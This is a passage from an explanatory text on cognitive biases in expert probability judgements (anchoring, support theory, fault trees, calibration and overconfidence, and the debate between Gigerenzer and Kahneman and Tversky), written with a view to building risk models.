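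An expert with a poor memory can improve her estimate by checking her records. But if she is a specialist who sees only patients other doctors couldn't treat, her records will be as unrepresentative as her memories.

Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician judging whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide. She thinks of the suicidal patients she has known, because they are the most memorable, and notices that nearly all of them were severely depressed. If she concludes that severely depressed patients are likely to attempt suicide, this is another case of confusion of the inverse, because most depressed patients never do. She could easily make this mistake if someone building a diagnostic program asked her, "What percentage of severely depressed patients attempt suicide?"

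### Starting numbers

People's estimates also tend to stay too close to the number they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than this obviously irrelevant number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

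Anchoring has held up well in large replications. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers tried four anchoring questions on more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found the effect with all four.

An accurate figure can also act as an anchor. In the study of causes of death, Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that motor vehicle accidents cause 50,000 deaths a year and another that electrocution causes 1,000. The first group gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Both figures were accurate, but the choice of example probably still affected people's answers.

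Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust a starting number in the right direction but stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so those who began with 8 × 7 started from a higher number.

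Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later proposed selective recall as another explanation. To decide whether the African share is higher or lower than 65%, people first consider whether it might be 65%. This makes them think of facts that fit a high number, such as how many countries Africa has, and they base their estimate on those.

The results with the wheel fit both explanations, but paying people for accuracy didn't help, which suggests that laziness alone didn't make them stop adjusting. Selective recall doesn't explain the multiplication results very well, because the students had no relevant facts to recall. Both explanations may therefore be right. Insufficient adjustment may matter more for numbers that people work out themselves, and selective recall for numbers that someone else gives them.

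Anchoring can also lead people to answer two versions of the same question differently. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people named a value so high or so low that they would give odds of 9 to 1 against the true figure lying beyond it. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave their own odds, which had a median of only 3 to 1.

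The first group probably started from their best guess and didn't move far enough from it. Their values weren't extreme enough, since the true figure lay beyond them 24% of the time instead of 10%. The second group may have started from even odds. They erred slightly in the other direction, giving an average probability of 34% to things that happened 26% of the time.

An expert is likely to anchor on a number in the question, as in "The old model put this failure rate at 2%. What would you put it at?"

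### Chains of events and weak links

Anchoring can also explain why people misjudge combinations of events. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose which of these events to bet on:

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing red once from a bag that is 50% red | 0.5 | 50% |
| Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ | 48% |
| Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ | 52% |

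People were offered bets on drawing red marbles, and they put the marble back after each draw. Most preferred a bet on seven reds in a row, with a 90% chance of red on each draw, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. Most also preferred that single draw to a bet on at least one red in seven draws, with a 10% chance on each. Both times they chose the less likely event. If people start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust far enough, they will overestimate the chance that all of several events happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

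The errors can be much larger in practice than in these bets. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of going well. The chance that they all go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Or suppose a machine has 500 parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, and stops if any part fails. The chance that it stops this year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Someone who thinks mainly about how reliable each step or part is will be too optimistic in both cases.

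These calculations assume that the events are independent. That assumption can be badly wrong for backup systems, which are useful only if they don't all fail together. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Multiplying the five systems' small failure probabilities would have made this outcome look nearly impossible.

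A Bayesian network can combine the parts' failure probabilities itself, as long as the modeller has included the ways the parts can fail together. The expert's tendency to anchor matters more if the modeller asks directly for the probability that the whole machine will fail, as in "Each of these parts is very reliable, so how likely is the whole machine to stop this year?"

### Different descriptions of the same thing

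Even without an anchor, the wording of a question can change the answer. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses were. For diabetes, people who estimated how many of every 100,000 sufferers die gave an average of 487. People who estimated how many sufferers survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 52 deaths per 100,000. A third group was told how many sufferers had died and estimated how many had survived, and their answers were equivalent to 5,666 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 800. The highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest, although all three questions asked about the same death rate.

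Tversky and Derek Koehler (not the Koehler who reviewed the research on base rates) proposed a theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When people judge how likely A is as opposed to B, the probability they give is

P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

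Here s(A) is the support for A, which is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. If a detective investigating an unexplained death gives "homicide" a support of 2 and "some other cause" a support of 6, he gives homicide a probability of 2/8, or 25%.

Now someone asks him about "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" instead. This covers the same cases, but naming the two kinds, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, may remind him of possibilities he had overlooked. If the support rises to 3, the probability becomes 3/9, or 33%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If "accident, suicide or disease" has a support of 8 where "some other cause" had 6, the probability of plain "homicide" falls to 2/10, or 20%.

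The theory also predicts that people's estimates for separate possibilities will add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are three suspects, only one of whom can be guilty, and each has a support of 1. When a detective judges one suspect and thinks of the other two only as "someone else", he might give those two a combined support of 1.5 instead of 2. He then gives each suspect a probability of 1/2.5, or 40%, which adds up to 120%. With only two suspects, the formula always gives a total of 100%, because the support for one is also the support against the other. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions. They also found that the excess over 100% was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

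A program can scale the three answers down so that they add up to 100%, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did with the cardiologists' numbers. That works well here because the detective treated the suspects alike. It would work less well if a modeller split one cause into several kinds and left the others whole. For example, if an expert gave one probability for a general electrical fault but separate ones for a worn pump, a cracked pump and a blocked pump, pump faults would still have too large a share after scaling.

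### The car that won't start

Unpacking matters a great deal to engineers because they often estimate risks with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested whether people notice missing branches.

Researchers showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw the tree with three of the named branches removed, and they should have added the percentages for those branches to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15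 years of experience.

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "All other", full tree | "All other", pruned tree: should be | "All other", pruned tree: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

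Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, though the mechanics did somewhat better. When the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of what they should have moved to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still missed more than half of what had been left out. In another study, students who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. So a risk analyst who leaves out some causes may make the whole system look safer, even to people who know it well.

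People might miss the removed branches because they don't think of those causes, because they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or because they trust that whoever drew the tree listed everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They concluded that the first, another example of availability, was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories could make the problem worse.

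Another reason may be that people start by giving every category an equal share and then don't adjust enough. Suppose an expert believes a cause accounts for 40% of failures but gives an answer halfway between that and an equal share. If the list has two categories, she will say 45%. If it has five, she will say 30%, although her belief hasn't changed. The less she knows, the closer to an equal share she is likely to stay. This may be why people gave Dick a 50% chance of being an engineer when there were two professions to choose from and his description contained nothing about his job.

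Starting from equal shares would also favour any cause that is listed as more than one item. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the fault tree more weight when they saw it split into two. Support theory predicts this too, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Similar effects can occur when an expert chooses from the ranges on a response scale.

A question such as "What percentage of pump failures come from worn seals, from blocked filters and from all other causes?" can lead to all of these errors. The estimate for "all other causes" is the most likely to be too low, and some networks use that number as a leak probability, the chance that an effect occurs through causes the model leaves out.

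## Does stated confidence match how often people are right?

An expert who gives 5% to "all other causes" is in effect 95% sure that her list contains the cause of the next failure. One failure can't show whether she should have been that sure, so psychologists test calibration over many judgements.

### How to read a calibration curve

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how to measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Researchers collect many probability judgements on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and group similar judgements, such as all those from 60% to 69%. They then plot the share of correct answers in each group against the average probability people stated. If someone is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

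What a point off the diagonal means depends on the question. If people choose one of two answers and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. If they give the probability of rain, from 0% to 100%, points below the diagonal across the whole scale mean only that they overestimate the chance of rain. Overconfidence on this scale puts points below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end, because a forecast of "no chance of rain" is also confident.

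Plotting a calibration curve takes a lot of data. Someone perfectly calibrated who gives 20 answers at 70% confidence should get about 14 right, but by luck she could get as few as 10 or as many as 18. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy takes fewer answers but can hide errors. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous imagines someone who is 60% sure of half her answers, 100% sure of the rest, and right 80% of the time in both cases. Her average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, though she is underconfident about the first half and overconfident about the second.

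### Certain but wrong

In 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments on the answers people are most certain of. People answered hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and said how likely they were to be right. When they said 100%, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time.

People might use "100%" loosely to mean "pretty sure", so the researchers asked for odds, which allow finer distinctions near certainty. People saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, chose the one that killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1. But when they said 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they said anything from 10,000 to 1 up to a million to 1, they were right 85 to 90% of the time, which would justify odds of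 only about 6 to 1 to 9 to 1.

A 20-minute lecture on odds didn't solve the problem. People who had heard it still said 1,000 to 1 when they should have said 5 to 1, an error of a factor of 200 on the scale that Bayes' rule uses. They also seem to have meant what they said. When the researchers offered bets based on the stated odds, 13 of 19 people accepted, although 12% of the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better were wrong. (The researchers didn't make them pay.)

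A modeller could correct for a constant amount of overconfidence by lowering people's stated confidence, but that wouldn't help if their confidence had nothing to do with their accuracy. In a 1984 magazine survey, Plous and Philip Zimbardo gave readers ten descriptions of American or Soviet actions and policies, with the countries' names removed, and asked which superpower each was about. The 3,500 people who replied got an average of 4.9 right, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. The correlation between a reader's confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.08.

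More information can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. In a 1965 study, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case history in four parts and asked the same multiple-choice questions after each part. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time, and their confidence averaged 33%. They grew more confident with each part, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident.

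### Ranges that are too narrow

Risk models also need quantities, such as how many hours a pump will last, and an expert usually gives these as a range. For a 98% range, she gives the truth a 1% chance of being below the low end and a 1% chance of being above the high end, so it should fall outside her ranges 2% of the time. Plous reports that the truth fell outside 32% of nearly 15,000 such ranges from various experiments.

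Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker wrote a ten-question quiz that asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers, such as the length of the Nile and the weight of an empty Boeing 747. A perfectly calibrated person has about a 74% chance of getting at least nine of the ten answers inside her ranges. Fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 people who took the quiz got that many.

The number of misses depends heavily on how the researchers ask. These results come from the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues:

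| Who gave the ranges, and how | True values outside the 98% range |
|---|---|
| Business students, before feedback | 39% |
| The same students, after feedback | 23% |
| People who had past figures for each quantity | 42% |
| Students who named values to fit given probabilities | 34% |
| Students who gave probabilities for given values | 5% |

Even after feedback that included an appeal to widen their ranges, the business students gave ranges that missed the truth more than ten times as often as they should have. The people with past figures had even less excuse, because a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have contained the answer for 11 of their 14 questions.

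The last two rows come from one experiment, and they differ widely. One group completed statements like "There is a 1% chance that Canada's population is above ___", and the other answered questions like "What is the probability that Canada's population is above 25 million?" The second group did better, perhaps because the values in the questions gave them an idea of the plausible range. But each group had only seven to nine people, and in two experiments with weather forecasters, those who named the values were better calibrated than those who gave probabilities.

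Peter Juslin and colleagues found a similar contrast in 1999. People were close to well calibrated when they chose between two answers but very overconfident when they gave ranges for the same kind of quantity. Anchoring may partly explain this, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 24 quantities.

Experts' ranges that are too narrow are especially dangerous in models with several layers, because the errors at each level compound instead of cancelling out. Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss the Rasmussen report, a $3 million study of nuclear power safety that used ranges for failure rates at each level of its analysis.

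### Experts in different fields

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. The ones he graded "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. By 1968, US Weather Bureau forecasters were giving numerical probabilities of rain. Their probabilities for the period just ahead differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points.

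Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players were very well calibrated when they predicted whether a player would win the promised number of tricks, but amateurs were overconfident.

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, better ones and found that physicists had generally understated their uncertainty. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The true value is 299,792, four times that margin away.

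Physicians judging pneumonia gave some of the worst results. When doctors at an outpatient clinic put the probability of pneumonia at 90%, only 20% of the patients had it (Dawson, 1995, *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*). But this may be a different error from overconfidence. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published in 1981) studied these doctors in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. They found that the doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia but responded sensibly to differences between symptoms and seemed to use base rates correctly. So the doctors may have known which patients were more likely to have pneumonia, even though their estimates were much too high.

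One reason doctors overestimate the probability of pneumonia could be that missing a case is worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. Dawson says that doctors' fear of regretting a missed diagnosis can raise their estimates. Forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 also gave probabilities of rain that were mostly too high, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest this was because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. A program that uses such estimates and also weighs how bad each mistake is would count the harm twice, once in the expert's probability and again in its own calculation.

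Overestimates are still common in medicine. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* summarizes a more recent survey of clinicians. Their typical estimate of the chance of pneumonia in a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray was 95%, but the evidence supports 65% at most.

Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' forecasts for many years and reported in 2005 that the experts were persistently overconfident. They were also no more accurate than people forecasting outside their specialities.

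Volunteers in a later forecasting tournament did much better. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test. On average, people were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They did worst when they were certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with 100% confidence only 84%.

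### Does feedback explain the differences?

The obvious explanation for these differences is feedback. A weather forecaster gives a probability every day and soon finds out whether it rained, and a bridge player learns the result of a hand within minutes. Political forecasts may take years to resolve, and even then people may argue about who was right.

Doctors often never learn whether their diagnosis was right. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. The physicians therefore learned which symptoms went with pneumonia only from the patients they had chosen to X-ray. A doctor who never X-rays patients without a fever can't find out how many of them have pneumonia.

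Other medical results fit this explanation less well. Dawson reports that emergency doctors were generally well calibrated about heart attacks, except that their estimates between 30% and 70% were too high. Hospitals usually find out soon whether a patient has had a heart attack. But they also find out which intensive care patients die, and doctors' calibration in predicting those deaths varied between studies.

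Experience with one kind of question may not help with another. In a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, people whom Lichtenstein and colleagues describe as weather forecasters predicted average temperatures and total rainfall up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues calculate that about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. Another expert predicted attendance for 175 films and double bills at two local cinemas over more than a year. He learned the actual attendance each time, but his predictions showed signs of improvement only in the first few days.

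The tournament gives the best evidence on training because Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability beforehand.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
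| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

In the tournament, an hour of training more than halved overconfidence among people working alone. The training included a quiz on which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been. More years of experience in the tournament didn't improve calibration. But everyone received regular scores, so we can't tell how they would have done without feedback.

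People may benefit more from seeing how their probabilities compare with the results than from just learning the results. A cinema expert who was wrong about one film can blame the weather, but if he sees that a third of the results fell outside his 98% ranges, he has a reason to widen them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that this kind of training improved calibration on the task people practised, but helped only modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others.

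### Tricky questions

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much apparent overconfidence came from how researchers chose their questions. Suppose you don't know which of two German cities is larger, but you know that only one has a team in the top football league. You choose that city and say you are 80% sure, because you have learned that this clue is right about 80% of the time. If someone picks pairs of cities at random, you will be right about that often. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If they choose pairs so that the clue is wrong half the time, you will be right only 50% of the time and seem badly overconfident, although 80% was a good estimate for cities in general.

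Researchers drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked students about every pair. The students were about 71% confident and 72% correct. On a set of general knowledge questions, the same students were 67% confident but only 53% correct. After each block of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right, and these estimates weren't too high for either set. So a person can be too sure of individual answers and still have a realistic idea of how many she got right.

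Lichtenstein and colleagues had seen part of this problem in 1976, when they warned against "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. They recommended using many questions as protection, but that doesn't help if the questions all come from people who like surprising facts. A 2000 literature review by Juslin and two colleagues found that average overconfidence was about 9 points with selected questions and close to zero with representative ones.

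But the city questions were also easier than the general knowledge ones, and people are usually less overconfident about easy questions, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments from 1977, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time but 68% confident. As accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, overconfidence shrinks, and above 80% people are often underconfident. Oskamp had found the same pattern with personality test profiles in 1962. Psychologists and students were generally overconfident, but on the easy profiles they were 87% correct and 83% confident.

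In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states. When the question was which state had a larger share of high school graduates in its population, people were about 66% confident but right about half the time, so choosing the pairs at random had not made them well calibrated on a hard topic.

Juslin and others replied that the hard-easy effect is itself partly a statistical artefact. People choosing between two answers can't give a confidence below 50%, so if they know nothing, any error in their confidence has to be upwards. Also, if you call questions hard because many people got them wrong, you will pick out some that were misleading or that people got wrong by bad luck, as well as those on difficult topics. People couldn't have known to lower their confidence for the misleading or unlucky ones.

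Random variation in stated confidence can have a similar effect. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of being right on every question, but says 70% half the time and 90% the other half, at random. She will look underconfident when she says 70% and overconfident when she says 90%. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can make the same data look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how you analyse them. But the average confidence in this example is still 80%, so such variation doesn't easily explain why people's average confidence is higher than their average accuracy.

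Forecasts are a good test of Gigerenzer's objection, because nobody can choose a question for its surprising answer before the answer exists. Plous describes studies by Lee Ross and colleagues, with more than 10,000 judgements, in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour and were overconfident by about 10 to 15 points. The tournament's organizers tried to choose difficult questions, yet the forecasters were overconfident by only about 2 points. So people can be overconfident without tricky questions, but the amount varies. The case against Gigerenzer's explanation is strongest for ranges. Joshua Klayman and colleagues found in 1999 that even with randomly chosen questions, people's ranges were far too narrow, while their answers to two-choice questions showed little overconfidence.

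### Too little confidence in strong evidence

In Ward Edwards's poker chip experiments, people made too little of good evidence. This conservatism seems to be the opposite of overconfidence. After seeing eight red chips and four blue ones drawn from a bag, people typically said they were 70 to 80% sure that it was the mostly red bag, when they should have been 97% sure.

Griffin and Tversky argued that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warm the praise is, and weight is how well the writer knows the candidate.

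The urn problem from earlier shows how strength and weight should combine. If strength is the surplus of red balls as a share of all the balls drawn, and weight is the number drawn, multiplying them gives the surplus, which determines the odds:

| Balls drawn | Strength | Weight | Surplus of red | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red, 1 white | 3/5 = 60% | 5 | 3 | 2³ = 8 to 1 |
| 12 red, 8 white | 4/20 = 20% | 20 | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 to 1 |

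Griffin and Tversky found that people gave too little weight to sample size when judging evidence. They asked people about a coin that, when spun, favoured one side by 3 to 2, without saying which side. The probability that it favours heads is 88% after either five heads in five spins or 19 heads in 33, because heads outnumber tails by five in both cases. But people's median estimate was a little over 90% in the first case and about 60% in the second.

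The same habit can make people overconfident when evidence is striking but scarce, and underconfident when it is plentiful but unremarkable. A doctor might be too sure of a diagnosis after one dramatic symptom, and not sure enough after a dozen test results that each weakly support it. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of decades of experiments with bags and chips fits this account. It found that people usually infer too little, especially from large samples.

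Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler tested a simpler idea in a 2025 paper. They proposed that people know which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how much it should change their minds, so they treat all evidence as closer to average than it is. Suppose that a typical piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and that people respond as if each piece were halfway between its true ratio and 4 on the log-odds scale. Starting from even odds, they would react like this:

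| True likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Ratio people act on | Probability they state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 30 | 97% | 11 | 92% |

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The pattern appeared in abstract experiments, in a more realistic experiment, and in data from sports betting and financial markets. The market data are useful because people had money at stake and no experimenter chose the questions.

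Their idea can't explain the urn problem by itself, though. If people only moved every likelihood ratio towards the average, they would still find 16 to 1 more convincing than 8 to 1. To explain why they prefer the draw of four red and one white, you also need the fact that they neglect sample size.

A modeller who moves all of an expert's probabilities towards 50% would correct her only when she is overconfident. If she reached a probability from many small pieces of evidence, it might already be too close to 50%, and moving it closer would make it worse.

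## Do the errors show irrational reasoning or badly posed questions?

Gerd Gigerenzer's complaint about tricky quiz questions was part of a much wider attack on Kahneman and Tversky's work. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that most of the errors they reported don't violate probability theory, and that their heuristics were "meant to explain what does not exist". Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that he had refuted a caricature of their work. Gigerenzer (1996) answered them in the same journal issue, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. The exchange is bad-tempered and mixes up several disagreements that are easier to judge separately.

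### Does a one-off event have a right probability?

Some statisticians hold that probability means only frequency. Since Linda either is a bank teller or she isn't, they consider a probability for her alone meaningless, so nobody can get it wrong. Gigerenzer objected to psychologists choosing the opposite view and using it to mark people's answers, though he didn't insist that everyone accept the frequency view. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had gone further in 1981 and proposed that the intuitions of untrained people are the final test of what is rational.

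Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. Someone who gives a 99% chance to an event and a 99% chance to its not happening has surely made a mistake, even if the event can happen only once. The conjunction rule applies even without numerical probabilities. Even if you doubt that a particular patient has a definite probability of dying, he is less likely to die within a week than within a year, because anyone who dies within the week also dies within the year.

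Gigerenzer replied that context matters even here. If the patient is on the verge of death, a sensible person may take the question to mean "this week, or later in the year?" and answer "this week". This is a good point about how people understand questions, but it doesn't support the claim that one-off events have no probabilities, since the sensible person in his example compares the probabilities of two such events.

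The objection also covers only some of the findings. Kahneman and Tversky counted 12 biases in their 1974 article and said that only two concerned the probabilities of one-off events. Gigerenzer counted 13, five of which included such an example. On either count, most of the biases involved other judgements, such as estimating the number of African countries in the United Nations, which anyone can look up.

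Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, concluded that Gigerenzer's main point was much less extreme than the agnosticism his opponents attributed to him. On this reading, Gigerenzer accepts that there can be standards for judging one-off events, but objects that psychologists assumed a particular standard without arguing for it.

The taxicab problem shows why that complaint has some force. If the witness is right 80% of the time about each colour, Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. But the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that the answer depends on how witnesses behave. Suppose the court tested her with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. She knows that most cabs on the street are Green, so if she wants to make as few mistakes as possible there, she should say "Blue" only when she is fairly sure. In a standard model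 of perception, where her impressions of the two colours form two overlapping bell curves, she would then call 43% of Blue cabs Blue, but only 3% of Green ones. This raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 14, and the chance that the cab was Blue from 41% to about 71%. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, but only the second accounts for how the witness would adjust to the mix of cabs on the street.

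Gigerenzer calls standards that ignore such details "content-blind". His criticism works well against the claim that 41% is the only correct answer to the cab problem, but less well for the Linda problem, because no fact about bank tellers could make feminist bank tellers more numerous than bank tellers as a whole.

A more practical problem is that a question about a one-off event leaves out the reference class, the group of cases to which the event belongs. Gigerenzer (2001) argued that people fill in a class from their own perspective, often without noticing. If an engineer says that a pump has a 2% chance of failing this year, she may be thinking of all pumps of that model, only those as old as this one, or those in her own plant. Two engineers who agree on how often the pumps in each group fail could still give different numbers because they have different groups in mind.

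### What do people think "probable" means?

The word "probable" has everyday meanings besides the mathematical one, such as "plausible" and "supported by the evidence". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that people answering the Linda question reasonably choose one of these everyday meanings. The philosopher Paul Grice had observed that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, people can answer the question without reading Linda's description, because a feminist bank teller is always a bank teller. They therefore assume that the experimenter must mean something else.

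Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. To find out what the students thought "probability" meant in the problem, the researchers asked them to explain it to an imaginary person whose German was too weak for the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The most common explanation was "possibility". This is weak evidence, though, because "possibility" is an obvious simple word to offer a foreigner, and someone might offer it just as readily when explaining a weather forecast.

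In another experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the description of Linda a purpose by asking some people to rate how typical she was of each group before they ranked the statements by probability. Of these people, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the ranking. When people had to think aloud, the figures were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that once people had used the description, they were free to take "probability" mathematically. But rating typicality first could also help people who already understood "probability" mathematically, by showing them that resemblance and probability are separate questions.

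Hertwig and Gigerenzer also tried to explain why people do better when they estimate how many women are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky thought that imagining a definite number of women helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that people simply understand "how many" better than "probable". They compared several versions, each with 23 to 25 people:

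| What people had to do | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|
| Rank statements about Linda by probability | 88% |
| Estimate probabilities for Linda, drawn at random from 200 similar women | 67% |
| Estimate how many of 200 similar women fit each statement | 13% |
| The same, but with the description of Linda alone | 20% |
| The same, without the figure of 200 | 16% |

Mentioning 200 women didn't help much when the question asked for probabilities, and removing the figure did little harm when it asked "how many". This favours Hertwig and Gigerenzer. However, "how many of these women" still asks people to think about a group and its members, so removing the figure may not have removed the help that Kahneman and Tversky had in mind. Part of the improvement is also unrelated to either theory, because people break the rule about 30 percentage points less often when they estimate numbers than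 when they rank statements, whether the question is about probabilities or frequencies.

Researchers can avoid the word "probable" by asking people to bet on one of the statements. People who want to win then have to choose the statement that is more probable in the mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman found a lower error rate on the Linda problem when they used bets, which suggests that the word had caused some of the errors.

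They had also found errors in bets on sequences of green and red rolls of a die. One proposed explanation is that people thought only the number of each colour mattered. The chance of one green and four reds in five rolls, in any order, is 4.1%, compared with 8.2% for two greens and four reds in six rolls, so anyone who understood the bet this way would be right to choose the longer sequence. But most people in another group accepted the argument for the shorter sequence, so they seem to have understood that the order mattered, at least once someone pointed it out.

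Later researchers tried to rule out several misunderstandings at once. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, used unambiguous statements and found the error as often with bets as without. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A different conjunction fallacy*, reminded people that both events had to happen for them to win the money. They also discouraged people from reading the single event as "this one and not the other". Many people still bet more money on both events than on the single event.

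Katya Tentori reviews this research in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning* and concludes that the original experiments somewhat exaggerated the error rate, but that more than half of answers can still be wrong when a suitable problem is carefully worded. The errors in Marshall and Meins's game with coloured chips (2026) are also evidence against a purely linguistic explanation, because the game has no character sketch whose relevance people must work out. But people make far fewer errors in such games than in the Linda problem, so wording could still explain a good part of the difference.

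### Counting people

For the disease that affects 1% of people, someone who gets the figures as percentages has to work out

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10)

With natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one population, the calculation starts from the 8 sick and 99 healthy people in 1,000 who test positive:

8 / (8 + 99)

The answer is the same, but the second calculation has no multiplication and doesn't mention the base rate. The counts already reflect it, because the disease is rare in the 1,000 people too, so only 8 of those who test positive are sick. Counts that start with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, such as "80 of every 100 sick people and 10 of every 100 healthy people test positive", leave out the base rate.

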